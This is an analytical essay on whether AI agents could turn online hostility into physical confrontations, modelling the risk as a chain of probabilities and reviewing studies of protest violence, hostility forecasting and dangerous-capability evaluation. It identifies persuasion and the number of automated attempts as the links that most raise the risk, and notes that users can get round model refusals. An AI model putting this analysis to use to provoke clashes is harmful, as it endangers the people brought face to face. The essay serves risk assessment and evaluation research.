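# How well AI agents could engineer offline conflict from public social data

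## What has to happen before online hostility becomes a physical confrontation?

Social media platforms hold a large public record of who dislikes whom. People insult each other by name, groups denounce rival groups, and organisers post the time and place of their next rally. This is all public social data, which means the posts, comments, follows, event pages and profiles that anyone can read without special access. Security analysts read it to anticipate trouble at demonstrations. The worry is that somebody could use it to cause trouble instead, by having an AI system find people who are already hostile to one another and bring them face to face.

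People have tried something like this by hand, most famously when Russian operators called rival rallies in Houston in 2016. Now an AI agent might do the work. An agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser, accounts and messages. In RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit*, Kenneth Yeo Yaoren, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, explains that a chatbot produces text or pictures on request, while an agent breaks a broad objective into tasks, retains context and can pass tasks to sub-agents. Yeo writes about extremist recruitment, and he reports no evidence so far of organised use of chatbots for it. He is mostly concerned about labour, because a human recruiter can cultivate only so many people at once.

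### The chain and its arithmetic

An attempt to turn online hostility into a physical confrontation depends on four conditions. The parties must already be hostile. The instigator must know who they are and where to find them. Some contact must then move them to act, and finally both sides must be in the same place at the same time.

Of the conditions for a physical confrontation, hostility is the most common. In *The social psychology of protest*, a review of three decades of research on why people protest, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) write that "grievances abound while protest does not." Most of the obstacles come later. In a Dutch study described in the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, Klandermans and Oegema (1987) found that 74 percent of the people they sampled opposed the deployment of cruise missiles, but only 4 percent went to a large demonstration against it, or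 about one opponent in eighteen. Those who went had been in contact with the peace movement, thought that going would have some effect, knew others who were going, and were not kept away by illness or work.

Some people who intend to act don't follow through, even when the act takes as little effort as signing a petition. In a later Dutch study that the same chapter describes, 18.2 percent of those who intended to sign a petition against the missiles changed their minds within months, and 14.8 percent of the rest never signed either, so only about 70 percent signed. These campaigns were lawful and had known organisers and wide public sympathy, so a stranger trying to arrange a hostile meeting would probably do worse, though these figures don't show how much worse.

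Risk analysts have a standard way to write such a chain down. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat harm as the end of a sequence of events and estimate the chance of each step. They developed the method on cyberattacks, but they intend it to cover harmful manipulation as well, which is the developers' name for the risk that a model is used to change beliefs and behaviour in damaging ways. For the present case the chain reads:

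P(confrontation) = P(hostile) × P(found, given hostile) × P(moved, given hostile and found) × P(both present, given all of that)

Suppose the four values are 0.9, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Their product is 0.0009, so about 9 in 10,000 attempts would end in a confrontation. If an AI system picked hostile parties without error, the first value would rise to 1 and the number of confrontations would rise from 9 to 10. If it instead got better at moving people, so that the third value rose from 0.02 to 0.2, the number would rise from 9 to 90.

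| Link | Illustrative chance, given the earlier links | Confrontations per 10,000 attempts if this link alone became certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parties are hostile | 0.9 | 10 |
| The agent knows who and where they are | 0.5 | 18 |
| Contact moves them to act | 0.02 | 450 |
| Both sides are present together | 0.1 | 90 |

The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. Improving a link with probability p can multiply the total probability by at most 1/p. Perfecting a link that already works nine times in ten would therefore raise the total by only about 11%, while perfecting one that works twice in a hundred could raise it fiftyfold. Because the risk depends mostly on the weakest links, an evaluator learns very little about whether a model could produce a confrontation by showing that it is very good at spotting hostility in public posts.

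An AI system could raise the risk by trying more often, even if no step in the chain became more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to reach harder targets. On the illustrative numbers, a thousand independent attempts would give about a 59 percent chance of at least one confrontation. Assuming independence favors the attacker, since a platform that notices one account may remove the rest. But the number of attempts is what automation can increase most easily, and an estimate for a single attempt leaves it out.

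The conditions in the formula matter too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the later steps of a staged cyberattack depend on the earlier ones, but simpler risk models often treat the steps as independent. In the fourth link, if each side had a one in ten chance of turning up, independently of the other, both would turn up one time in a hundred. But counter-demonstrators come because demonstrators are coming, so the true figure could be several times higher. Similarly, the third link is the chance of moving people who really are hostile to act, which a persuasion experiment on ordinary volunteers doesn't measure. Hostile people might be more willing to act than those volunteers, or more suspicious of a stranger who urges them to.

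Confrontations also happen in ways the chain leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, since splitting a scenario into finer steps excludes more of the real routes to the same outcome. The product of the probabilities therefore applies only to one kind of deliberate attempt and does not estimate how often hostile people meet.

### Kinds of hostility, and what counts as success

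The values in the chain depend on whether the hostility is interpersonal or intergroup. Interpersonal hostility is between particular individuals who know or have singled out each other, while intergroup hostility is directed at people because of the group they belong to. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans describe the psychological shift from the first to the second as a move from "I" to "we", after which people think and act as members of their group. For a feud between two named people to become physical, both have to be found and both have to come. With a group, any of its members will do, and groups often announce their own gatherings. The link that requires knowing who and where is therefore much less likely to hold for individuals than for groups, and evidence about one kind of hostility does not carry over to the other.

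An offline confrontation is a physical meeting of hostile parties, whether or not it turns violent. Most confrontations do not. The sociologist Randall Collins studied how fights start using video recordings, photographs, interviews and first-hand observation. In *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence*, Collins (2009) concludes that tension and fear dominate such encounters and prevent most threatened violence. Anger mostly comes out as bluster. When two large groups face each other, the typical result is a standoff that ends in boredom, and people's prior intentions do not determine what happens.

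*The Escalation and Inhibition of Violence*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, compares four periods of far-right and anti-minority protest, including Charlottesville in 2017 and Chemnitz in 2018. Violence was sporadic even during the most violent protests, and it usually followed something that disrupted the normal course of the day, which makes it hard to predict.

Counts of protests and riots give widely different rates of violence. Waging Nonviolence (2025) reported injuries to participants or damage to property at 2 of 4,770 anti-Trump protests in April and May 2025. The *Raleigh Report* (2026) by ACLED, which records political violence and protest, classed 11.3 percent of more than a million protests and riots over about six years as riots. The first count covers one largely nonviolent movement in one country, while the second includes all kinds of mob violence.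 Both include events at which no opponent appeared, so neither gives the chance that two hostile parties who meet will become violent. That chance is the fifth factor in the chain. If it were one in ten, again only for illustration, about one of the 9 confrontations in 10,000 attempts would be violent. Murray and colleagues' equation has a separate term for the severity of harm, in which a single death would count heavily.

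Predicting a confrontation is different from causing one. CREST's *Digital Traces of Offline Mobilisation* describes how psychologists and data scientists studied records of people's online activity around the People's Vote march against Brexit in London in October 2018, which drew an estimated 700,000 people. The researchers measured how much each person's posts about the grievance intensified over time, and found that this predicted attendance only in combination with the likes the posts received. In the 24 hours around the march, people's online activity also showed that they were there or on their way.

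All of this is forecasting. The march would have gone ahead even if nobody had analysed the posts, and the finding about likes does not establish that handing out more likes would have produced more marchers. In statistical notation, P(attends | liked) is the share of attenders among people whose posts happened to get likes, while P(attends | do(liked)) is the share there would be if someone supplied the likes. Jackson and colleagues list the mathematics of such interventions among the tools that AI risk modelling needs. An agent could accurately forecast a clash that was going to happen anyway, and it could cause a confrontation with hardly any forecasting if it approached enough people.

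### What a test of an AI model would ask

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable serious harm if someone tried to use it that way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm, for a particular actor who already has certain resources. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. A movement leader with thousands of trusting followers gains little from a machine that drafts appeals, while someone with no followers gains the appeals but still lacks an audience. CSIS gives this as the reason political influence remains difficult even though AI can generate propaganda at scale.

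Studies in biology show that a result for one step can mislead about the whole process. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 people in a real laboratory, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed the work. Similarly, AI may help someone write a plan to bring two hostile groups face to face without making them more likely to meet.

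Evaluators are not well placed to assess the whole chain of steps from online hostility to physical confrontation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes psychological manipulation among the capabilities that need assessment, but describes the science of assessing them as not fully mature. According to *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a modular testing framework, the closest existing tests are specific to one developer, cover a single capability, or produce separate measurements that do not combine into one profile. Separate scores are of limited use here because the probability of each step depends on the step before it.

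Capability also differs from willingness. A model may be able to do something and refuse, or agree and then do it badly. Researchers call the tendency to act in a certain way a propensity, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities and still lacks an equally good formal model for propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity for unsafe behaviour with their rating on a public leaderboard of general ability and found the two largely unrelated. Refusals lower the risk from a model as its developer releases it, but they are poor evidence of what the model could do once a user had got round them. A capability test therefore has to measure what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do.

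### What is publicly visible

Public social data excludes a great deal, including closed groups and private messages. Only members whom an administrator has let in can see a closed group's contents, and only the sender, the recipients and sometimes the platform can see a private message. Platforms also limit access to public posts by restricting who may use their programming interfaces, the channels through which software can request data in bulk, and for what purposes. Any visitor may therefore be able to read a given post without being able to collect the complete set.

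The hostility that remains visible over-represents people who like to quarrel in front of others, and CREST warns that voicing a grievance online does not necessarily imply dangerous intentions. Analysts who look for signs of trouble discount much of this hostility. Keneally and Holt advise in *A Field Guide for Assessing Chances of Online to Offline Mobilization* that a lone comment with little engagement is often less concerning than comments that recur and win encouragement from others.

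Much of the planning happens out of public view. According to *Micromobilization*, friends, relatives and neighbours influenced who intended to join the Dutch peace march more than contact from peace organisations did, and people seldom discuss such plans with them on a public page. Yeo expects that extremist recruiters who use agents will make first contact on open platforms and then steer people into private communities. Public silence before an event can therefore mean either that nobody is planning anything or that the planners have moved to a closed group. An agent that had messaged both sides would know a little more, because it would have any replies. It would still not know what the recipients then said to their friends, and in the Dutch studies those conversations strongly influenced whether people acted.

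## Can public posts show which groups will clash?

Rival groups argue partly in public, even when they plan in private. A group that wants a crowd has to publish a date and a meeting point, its opponents publish theirs, and each side comments on the other's posts. Several research teams have compared such posts with what happened on the street and found associations. But the main studies explain past events, and much of the trouble they count was not between rival groups.

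### Arguments on event pages

The study closest to this question appears in Gallacher's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Online Intergroup Conflict* (2021). He also published it with Marc Heerdink and Miles Hewstone as *Online Engagement Between Opposing Political Protest Groups via Social Media* (2021). It covers 25 rallies, 20 in Britain and five in the United States. At each, a right-wing march and a left-wing counter-protest met in the same town on the same day, and both sides had Facebook pages for the event. Gallacher collected 73,632 comments and excluded any posted after the planned start, so that the comments came before any violence.

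Gallacher trained a neural network to separate comments addressed to the writer's own side from comments addressed to the other side. It agreed with human coders on 89 percent of 1,000 test comments. Other software scored each comment for tone, toxicity (how likely it is to drive someone out of the conversation) and integrative complexity (how much the writer acknowledges and connects several viewpoints). Gallacher used police reports, news coverage and videos to decide whether each event had been violent. He also built a severity scale from indicators such as thrown objects, arrests and injuries.

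About a third of all comments crossed from one side to the other. The average was 28 percent before violent events and 15 percent before peaceful ones. The best-fitting equation was:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.38E − 3.20C

Here p is the probability of violence, a is a constant, E is the percentage of comments that crossed between the sides, and C is ten times the average complexity score. Violence was more likely when the two sides argued with each other more. Each extra percentage point of cross-group comments multiplied the odds of violence by 1.46. Toxicity is not in the equation because it did not improve the prediction. Its correlation with the severity of violence was only 0.15, against 0.52 for cross-group comments.

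The size of the estimate is much less certain than its direction. The coefficient of 0.38 has a standard error of 0.16, so each percentage point could plausibly multiply the odds of violence by anywhere from about 1.07 to 2. Violent and peaceful events differed by about 13 points. Over that distance, the low figure multiplies the odds by about 2.4 and the high one by about 8,000. Twenty-five events are too few to tell a mild association from near-certainty. The result for complexity is even less certain, because the average score was slightly higher at violent events (1.27) than at peaceful ones (1.25). Low complexity goes with violence only once the equation also accounts for cross-group comment.

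Gallacher's equations contain only measures of the text. They do not control for the size of the crowd, the groups' record at earlier rallies or the country. Gallacher did check whether the number of comments mattered and found that it did not. His table of events shows physical contact between the groups at four of the five American rallies and six of the twenty British ones. If the American pages also carried more argument between the sides, part of the association would only reflect a difference between the two countries.

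Gallacher also kept no names, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the people who argued online were the ones who showed up in person. Nor could he tell genuine users from troll accounts. He thinks this doesn't affect his results, because a provocation has the same effect on its reader whoever wrote it. That may be right for a study of how groups come to see each other, but troll accounts are a problem for prediction, because a few outsiders could raise the share of cross-group comments even if neither group had become readier to fight.

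### Fitting and forecasting

Gallacher fitted his equation to 25 events, using the same events to choose the variables and estimate their weights. A forecast is a harder test because the researcher must fix the equation before applying it to events that weren't used to build it. His criterion for choosing among equations penalises extra variables, but it can't show how well the chosen equation would predict the outcome of the next rally. With five measures and only 25 outcomes, some combination will usually fit well.

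Applying very crude rules to Gallacher's records shows how easy this is. The groups came into physical contact at 10 of the 25 events, and there was a heavy police presence at 22.

| Rule | Events it gets right (of 25) | Events with contact that it flags (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect no contact anywhere | 15 | 0 |
| Expect contact wherever there was a heavy police presence | 13 | 10 |
| Expect contact at every American event | 18 | 4 |

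The rule about American events is right 72 percent of the time without using any comments. But it is nearly useless for prediction because it was based on outcomes that were already known, and nobody should expect it to hold for the next 25 rallies. Any pattern found in a sample this small is suspect for the same reason until someone tests it on new events.

The row for police presence is more informative. Gallacher treats a heavy presence as a sign that the authorities expected violence. The police were out in force at 22 events, including all 10 where the groups came into contact. As a predictor of contact, a heavy presence therefore had a precision (the share of flagged events where contact occurred) of 45 percent. The comparison is rough, because reports written after the event may have counted officers who arrived once trouble had begun, and a strong police line may have prevented contact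 that would otherwise have happened.

The choice of events also limits the study, because Gallacher included a rally only if the other side had organised a counter-protest at the same place on the same day. Both sides were therefore already hostile and committed to turning up, so most of the steps described in the previous section had already happened. His equation covers only which of these meetings became violent, so it cannot predict which rallies will draw opponents or which hostile groups might meet if no event brought them together.

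### Two studies of protest and arrest

Larger studies measure something further from a clash between rival groups. In *From Posts to Pavement, or Vice Versa?*, Yan, Chiang and Lin (2024) studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. They began with 108,443 Facebook posts that they could connect to a place and 1,406 protests recorded by the Crowd Counting Consortium, a volunteer project. Dropping cities with too little data left 48,817 posts in 57 cities over 19 days. They counted a protest as confrontational if anyone was injured or arrested.

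Yan and colleagues had people label 857 posts as supporting or opposing the protesters or the police, and used a language model to label the rest. They then tested whether opinion in each day's posts about a city was associated with confrontation there over the following days. When online support for the protesters was one standard deviation higher, the odds of above-median confrontation about two days later were roughly a third lower, and the odds of above-median property damage were roughly half as high.

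This study controlled for factors including earlier confrontations in the same city, its population, density and racial composition, the party in power in the state, and the national volume of posts about the protests. The team also calculated that a hidden factor would need to be associated with both the posts and the confrontations by a risk ratio of at least about 2.2 to cancel the results. An association that strong is fairly demanding but possible. For example, a mayor who publicly sided with the protesters and told the police to hold back might have produced both more supportive posts and fewer arrests.

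The posts came before the arrests, but the model was again fitted to past events and not tested on cities or days it had not seen. The two sides were protesters and police, and only 5 of the 857 hand-labelled posts supported the police, so the team could measure the mood on one side far better than on the other. Arrests are also an awkward measure of a crowd's hostility, because the police decide whether to make them. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find clashes by searching for heated language, since less confrontation followed in the cities with the most posts supporting an angry movement.

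Moral tweets, by contrast, increased on days of violence in Baltimore in 2015, when the city protested over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody. For *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests* (2018), Mooijman, Hoover and three colleagues bought about 19 million tweets from cities where people protested over Gray's death. They trained a neural network on 4,800 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral content, such as talk of injustice, and used it to label 18 million. Days with violent protest had 1.88 times as many moral tweets as days with no protest, while days with peaceful protest showed no clear increase. Since this compares tweets and violence on the same day, many of the tweets may have been reactions to the violence.

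The team used hourly data to examine whether moral tweets or arrests came first. When the count of moral tweets over the previous four hours was one unit higher on a standardised logarithmic scale, police made 1.27 times as many arrests in the next hour. The team adjusted for arrests in earlier hours and the usual daily rhythm. But arrests also predicted later moral tweets, though less strongly.

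The study draws on 18 million tweets, but the period it covers included only four days of violent protest, all during one crisis. That is very little evidence about when protest becomes violent. The team calls the results "suggestive". They fitted their model to those same weeks, and it predicts the number of arrests an hour ahead. That might give a police commander time to move some officers, but it would not help someone trying to work out days in advance which groups would fight.

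Mooijman and Hoover added three experiments, with 275, 201 and 289 participants, on attitudes to violence against the far-right marchers in Charlottesville. People who saw opposition to the far right as a moral issue found such violence more acceptable. In two of the experiments, some participants were told that most Americans shared their values and others that few did. The link appeared only among people who believed they were in the majority. These results are questionnaire answers, though, and participants risked nothing by calling violence acceptable.

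### Clashes also produce hostile posts

The two-way pattern in Baltimore is common. In the Black Lives Matter data, confrontations raised the odds of above-median online support for the protesters afterwards by a third to two fifths. In *Reclaim the Beach*, Thomas, Leggett and colleagues (2024) examined only this direction, from offline events to online posts, using tweets about a far-right rally on St Kilda beach in Melbourne in 2019. They classified 104 users as supporters of the rally and 872 as opponents. Contact between the two groups increased at the time of the rally, and both became angrier and used more "othering" language, which marks the other side as alien.

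That is very close to what Gallacher measured before his 25 events. The St Kilda rally set off the burst of argument between the camps on Twitter, but to a researcher who ignored when the tweets were posted, the burst would have looked like an excellent predictor of the rally. A count of users also reveals little about a crowd. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than eight to one among people who tweeted, but the ratio on the beach may have been different.

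Violence elsewhere also makes extremist groups more active online. *Triggered* (2026) estimated how active these groups would have been without particular violent events, and compared this with their real activity. Members posted significantly more after the murder of George Floyd, after Kyle Rittenhouse shot three people at a protest in 2020, and after a school shooting in Nashville in 2023. The Capitol riot of January 2021 also brought more people into the groups.

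Hostile posts that come before a fight may be reactions to an earlier one, which makes prediction harder than it seems, even for a researcher who is careful about dates. Suppose two groups fight in March and again in May, and the March fight fills April with hostile posts. Those posts would predict the May fight quite well even if they did nothing to cause it and contained no information beyond the fact that the groups had fought in March. The Baltimore and Black Lives Matter studies guard against this by including earlier arrests or confrontations in their equations. Gallacher's study does not include the groups' earlier fights, so some of the cross-group argument he measured may be a reaction to the previous rally.

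### Forecasts of unrest and the baselines they must beat

Posts should be judged by whether they improve on a forecast made from the recent record of events. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) used such a record to predict how the 2024 uprising would escalate. It tested its predictions with walk-forward validation, in which a model trains on the days up to a certain date, predicts what comes next, and repeats this from later dates. One of the models drew more than 91 percent of its predictive power from a single variable, the recent use of excessive force against protesters.

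During a revolution, large protests tend to follow large protests, so even a crude guess that tomorrow will be like today should be fairly accurate. Forecasts based on public posts should at least beat this guess, and preferably also beat a model like the Bangladeshi one.

The pattern also holds over longer periods. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a study of roadblocks in Bolivia, describes earlier work in which Hlatshwayo and Redl tried to predict unrest a year ahead from hundreds of socioeconomic indicators. The history of unrest was among the most reliable predictors, along with food prices and mobile phone use. Like related systems, the Bolivian project uses a statistical model for the regular part of the pattern and language processing only for what remains. This seems right, since a language model adds nothing by predicting a roadblock in a season when roadblocks always happen.

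*From Seasonality to Semantics* also describes a model that other researchers built to predict protests in several Latin American countries from cascades of activity on Twitter. They assumed that a large cascade is a visible sign of people preparing to mobilise. How useful a cascade is probably depends on what the posts are about. Posts about a future gathering are part of organising it, so they include the date and place and show that somebody intends to go, while posts that express general anger do not. Someone who reads the announcements will learn a lot about where crowds will be, but forecasting a crowd is much easier than forecasting whether it will fight.

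Language models can also make forecasts directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compared models that predicted violent conflict from their training data alone with the same models when they could retrieve recent, region-specific information. Recent information matters for rallies too, because a model's training data won't include a fight between two groups last Saturday. But this comparison measures only the effect of adding retrieved data. It doesn't show whether the better version also beats a simple count of last month's events, which is the important question here. Models have also improved so much since early 2025 that scores from that time would be a poor guide to what a current agent could do.

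Some forecasting systems already use social media. *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025) lists several, including EMBERS, which forecasts civil unrest from a mixture of social media, news reports and economic indicators. The accuracy of such a system doesn't show how much the posts contributed. To measure that, one would have to run the system with and without the posts and compare the results.

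Better models may also be limited by the information in the posts. The research by Collins and CREST in the previous section suggests that violence at a protest depends heavily on what happens on the day, such as a disruption to the expected route. Posts written the week before can't include those events. A stronger model might therefore read the signs in the posts more accurately and still be only slightly better at predicting which protests will turn violent.

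### Hostility is several different things

The studies so far also measured different things. Gallacher counted comments between opposing sides, Yan and colleagues measured support, and the Baltimore team counted moral language. One of these measures was associated with fewer confrontations, even though all three could be taken to show how heated a dispute is.

Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, divide hostility into six kinds of rhetoric: drawing a line between "us" and "them", presenting a group as a threat, blaming it for social problems, expressing contempt for it, denying its humanity, and calling for harmful action against it. They used a language model to label these in 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and X during the 2024 American presidential election.

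The kinds of rhetoric are related, some very strongly. A post that drew a line between groups had about twenty times the odds of also presenting the other group as a threat, after controlling for the other kinds, and threat and calls for action were almost as closely linked. The team also followed 2,513 narratives, meaning sets of posts about the same claim or event, and recorded when each kind of rhetoric first appeared. Contempt, line-drawing and calls for action tended to come early, talk of threat and dehumanising language came later, and blame came last. Where threat and calls for action appeared at different times, threat came first in only 40 percent of cases. An analyst who relied on dehumanising language to warn of calls for action would therefore usually be too late.

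This study measured only rhetoric, so it doesn't tie any of the six categories to an offline outcome. The "action" it describes is also mostly not the kind that leads to a street fight. The team's example is a demand that the government detain and deport people, which a person can make daily for years without going near an opponent. Of the offline studies, the one on the St Kilda rally comes closest to these categories, since "othering" resembles drawing a line between "us" and "them", and that language increased during the rally.

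Labelling errors matter more when real cases are rare. On a benchmark of 600 items, the model that Gerard and colleagues chose found 93 percent of the real cases and had a precision of 70 percent. But the team had deliberately made 44 percent of the items real cases. The figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 31 percent of the other items. If, for illustration, only 5 percent of posts were real cases, then at the same error rates the model would flag about 47 real cases and 294 false ones in every 1,000 posts, a precision of about 14 percent. The true precision could well be higher, because false cases are probably easier to rule out in an ordinary stream of posts than in the benchmark. Gerard and colleagues also found that their main results held when they simulated labelling errors. That supports conclusions about millions of posts taken together, but anyone acting on particular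 posts would still face many false alarms.

*HarmPot* (2024) instead rates directly how likely a post on Indian social media is to cause violence, on a scale from 0 to 3. Slurs and negative stereotypes normally score 1, justifications of violence 2, and explicit calls to violence 3. Annotators also record whether a post appeared around an election, a religious festival or a riot, because the same words can be more dangerous at such times. The scores are still the annotators' opinions about what might happen. A model trained on them would learn to imitate those opinions, and would predict violence no better than the annotators do unless somebody checked the scores against real events.

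### What the posts add to local knowledge

A police officer in a town with an upcoming rally knows the date and route, whether the other side is coming, and what happened last time. A regular reader of the local newspaper knows most of this too. This information is a strong starting point for predicting a clash, because the recent record of events is the best-supported predictor in the research on unrest, and because an announced counter-protest defined every one of Gallacher's cases.

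The police were out in force at all ten events where Gallacher's groups came into contact, which suggests that public posts would rarely reveal a clash the authorities would have missed. Posts might instead help reduce false alarms. If the amount of argument between the two sides really does separate violent meetings from peaceful ones, it could help an officer decide which 10 of the 22 heavily policed events needed the most attention. Testing this would mean keeping Gallacher's equation unchanged, publishing a probability for each of the next fifty or so rallies before it began, and comparing the results with what the local police had expected. Neither Gallacher nor the teams that studied Baltimore and the Black Lives Matter protests did this, so any improvement over local knowledge remains unmeasured.

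Public posts are more useful to an outsider who lacks the officer's local knowledge. A stranger in another country, or an AI agent working for one, could learn from event pages in a few minutes who is marching, where, and who plans to oppose them. This saves effort, but the information is no better than what the officer has, and it concerns meetings that the groups have already arranged themselves. These studies offer no evidence that anyone could tell from posts which hostile groups with no planned meeting would fight if something brought them together.

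## Can public posts show which individuals will come to blows?

Rival groups that plan to gather usually publish a date and a place, but two people quarrelling online seldom do, and such quarrels far outnumber rallies. Researchers can predict quite well which online exchanges will turn hostile. They know much less about which will lead to a physical fight, because the large prediction studies don't track what happens offline.

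### Forecasting hostile comments

In *Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram*, Liu, Guberman and colleagues (2018) tried to predict hostile comments before anyone wrote them. They collected more than 15 million comments, starting from accounts that seemed to belong to American teenagers, and paid workers to label 30,987 of them on 1,134 posts. A comment counted as hostile if it contained harassing, threatening or offensive language aimed at a specific person or group. At least one hostile comment appeared on 591 of the posts.

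Liu and colleagues used a logistic regression, as Gallacher did for his rallies. Its inputs were the comments before the first hostile one and some of the users' earlier activity. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen post that will attract hostility above a randomly chosen post that won't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.84 with an hour's warning and 0.82 with ten hours'.

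In a second task, the model used everything up to a post's first hostile comment to predict whether the post would end up with ten or more. It scored 0.91, but the team made the task easier by leaving out posts with two to nine hostile comments, so the model only had to distinguish posts with ten or more from posts with one.

Predicting a fight would require identifying both people, but the model learned more about the likely victim than about the likely attacker. Predicting hostility three hours ahead, it reached an AUC of 0.79 using only the words of the comments. Adding the comments on the same person's previous post raised this to 0.83, because people who had attracted hostility before tended to attract it again. Adding what the current commenters had recently written elsewhere lowered it to 0.71. The reason seems to be that on 494 of the 591 hostile posts, the first hostile comment came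 from someone who had not yet commented there.

The scores also come from a sample with equal numbers of hostile and non-hostile posts. With three hours' warning, the best model caught 78 percent of the hostile posts, and about 76 percent of the posts it flagged were hostile. If only one post in ten attracted hostility, the same error rates would mean that about 25 percent of flagged posts were hostile.

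Other researchers try to predict when a civil conversation will turn into personal attacks. They mostly use Reddit debates and Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. *Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025) reviews 49 studies of this and related problems, such as predicting how far a hateful post will spread or whether a banned user will offend again. One team analysed 58 million tweets and found that toxic replies can be predicted partly from the shape of the conversation, including how deep and broad the tree of replies is and how few of the participants are connected to each other. Another team found that users whom moderators later banned had often shown recognisable bad behaviour well before the ban.

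There is no single score for how well these methods work. Ollagnier found that the studies use different labels and metrics and have no shared leaderboard, that more than 83 percent of the datasets are in English, and that few teams test a model on a platform other than the one it was trained on. Models also get worse over time as slang changes and abusive users find new ways around moderation. Liu and colleagues, however, used a simple method that predates large language models. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the scores of 0.82 and 0.91 are probably low estimates of what a current system could do with the same posts.

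### A hostile reply and a fight are different outcomes

Almost all the studies in Ollagnier's survey predict other online events. The closest they come to predicting physical violence is forecasting hate crime trends across whole populations, rather than violence between two particular people.

A good score at predicting hostile replies doesn't show that a model can predict fights. Anyone can write an insult in a few seconds from anywhere, but a fight requires both people to be in the same place and at least one of them to be willing to risk injury or arrest. In the Instagram data, an outsider typically insulted the person who had posted, that person's friends insulted the outsider back, and the exchange grew. None of this requires them to live near each other or to have met.

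Hostile replies are also much easier to study than fights. A platform stores each reply with the post that prompted it, so researchers can label thousands of outcomes from platform data alone. A fight leaves a record only if somebody films or reports it. Even then, researchers would have to establish who was behind each account and whether the fight was about the online quarrel.

### Reading threats in Chicago

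Desmond Patton, a professor of social work, has worked with computer scientists to study tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, whose quarrels sometimes end in shootings. He hopes to help outreach workers step in before anyone is hurt. In one of these projects, *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), Chang, Zhong and colleagues trained a neural network on 4,936 tweets from the circle of a 17-year-old gang member who was killed in 2014. Only 329 of the tweets were aggressive, even though the category included bragging and insults as well as threats.

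The best version of the network caught 46 percent of the aggressive tweets, and 38 percent of the tweets it flagged were aggressive. It used the author's recent posts and whom the author had been talking to, but this added only a few percentage points. The network also had a much easier task than forecasting a fight, since it only had to recognise aggression in existing tweets.

Many tweets are hard to interpret without local knowledge. Chang and colleagues describe one that looks like a remark about getting high but insults a dead member of a rival gang. Another is full of profanity and looks aggressive, but its author is grieving for a friend.

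Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) measured how much local knowledge matters in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*. They asked two people from the Chicago community and two graduate students in social work to label 1,851 tweets that contained images. After weeks of training, the students marked 2.9 and 4.8 percent of the tweets as aggressive, while the locals marked 13.4 and 20.3 percent. When the two groups disagreed about whether a tweet was aggressive, the locals were the ones who said it was about 95 percent of the time. They recognised faces, houses and hand gestures that meant nothing to the students.

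The local experts did not agree very closely with each other either. Their labels for aggression had a correlation of 0.54, and the students' had a correlation of 0.23. Patton and colleagues suggest that the locals may have been quicker to see aggression because missing a threat could get someone they knew killed. A current language model would probably interpret the slang far better than the 2018 network did, and it could search the news for the names of the dead. But some of what the experts knew came from living in the neighbourhood, and the labellers disagreed so much that it isn't clear whose labels the model should match.

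In the interview study *When Twitter Fingers Turn to Trigger Fingers*, 17 young Black men with current or former gang involvement explained how they would respond to particular tweets. They found some insults and taunts threatening, as well as the explicit threats. Their answers show how readers can interpret a post, but they were responding to examples in an interview, and people may not act as they say they would.

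Patton's group also studied what comes before aggressive posts, in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow and colleagues, 2018). The study examined 2,256 tweets by 235 users, and it again predicted tweets rather than offline violence. A tweet about loss, such as a death or an imprisonment, was followed by 13 percent more aggressive tweets the next day and 21 percent more the day after, with no clear effect after that. Only 25 users ever went from tweeting about loss to tweeting aggressively. The team hopes outreach workers could use those two days to offer grief counselling.

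### Most challenges in Chicago stayed online

The most direct evidence on what happened after such posts comes from *Code of the Tweet* (Stuart, 2019), a study of how young men associated with gangs on Chicago's South Side used social media to challenge their rivals. The sociologist Forrest Stuart directed an after-school violence prevention programme there and recruited 60 young men from five gang factions. He spent 20 to 50 hours a week observing them over two years, according to Stanford News' *Gang-associated youth avoid violence by acting tough online, Stanford sociologist finds* (2019). He also went through each day's posts with them and asked what they had meant by the posts and what had happened as a result.

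Stuart found that the majority of the challenges stayed online, but that could mean 55 percent or 99 percent, a big difference to anyone trying to predict violence. The finding also comes from young men in one part of one city who were in contact with a violence prevention programme. Still, Stuart could compare what people posted with what they did, which an outsider reading the posts can't do.

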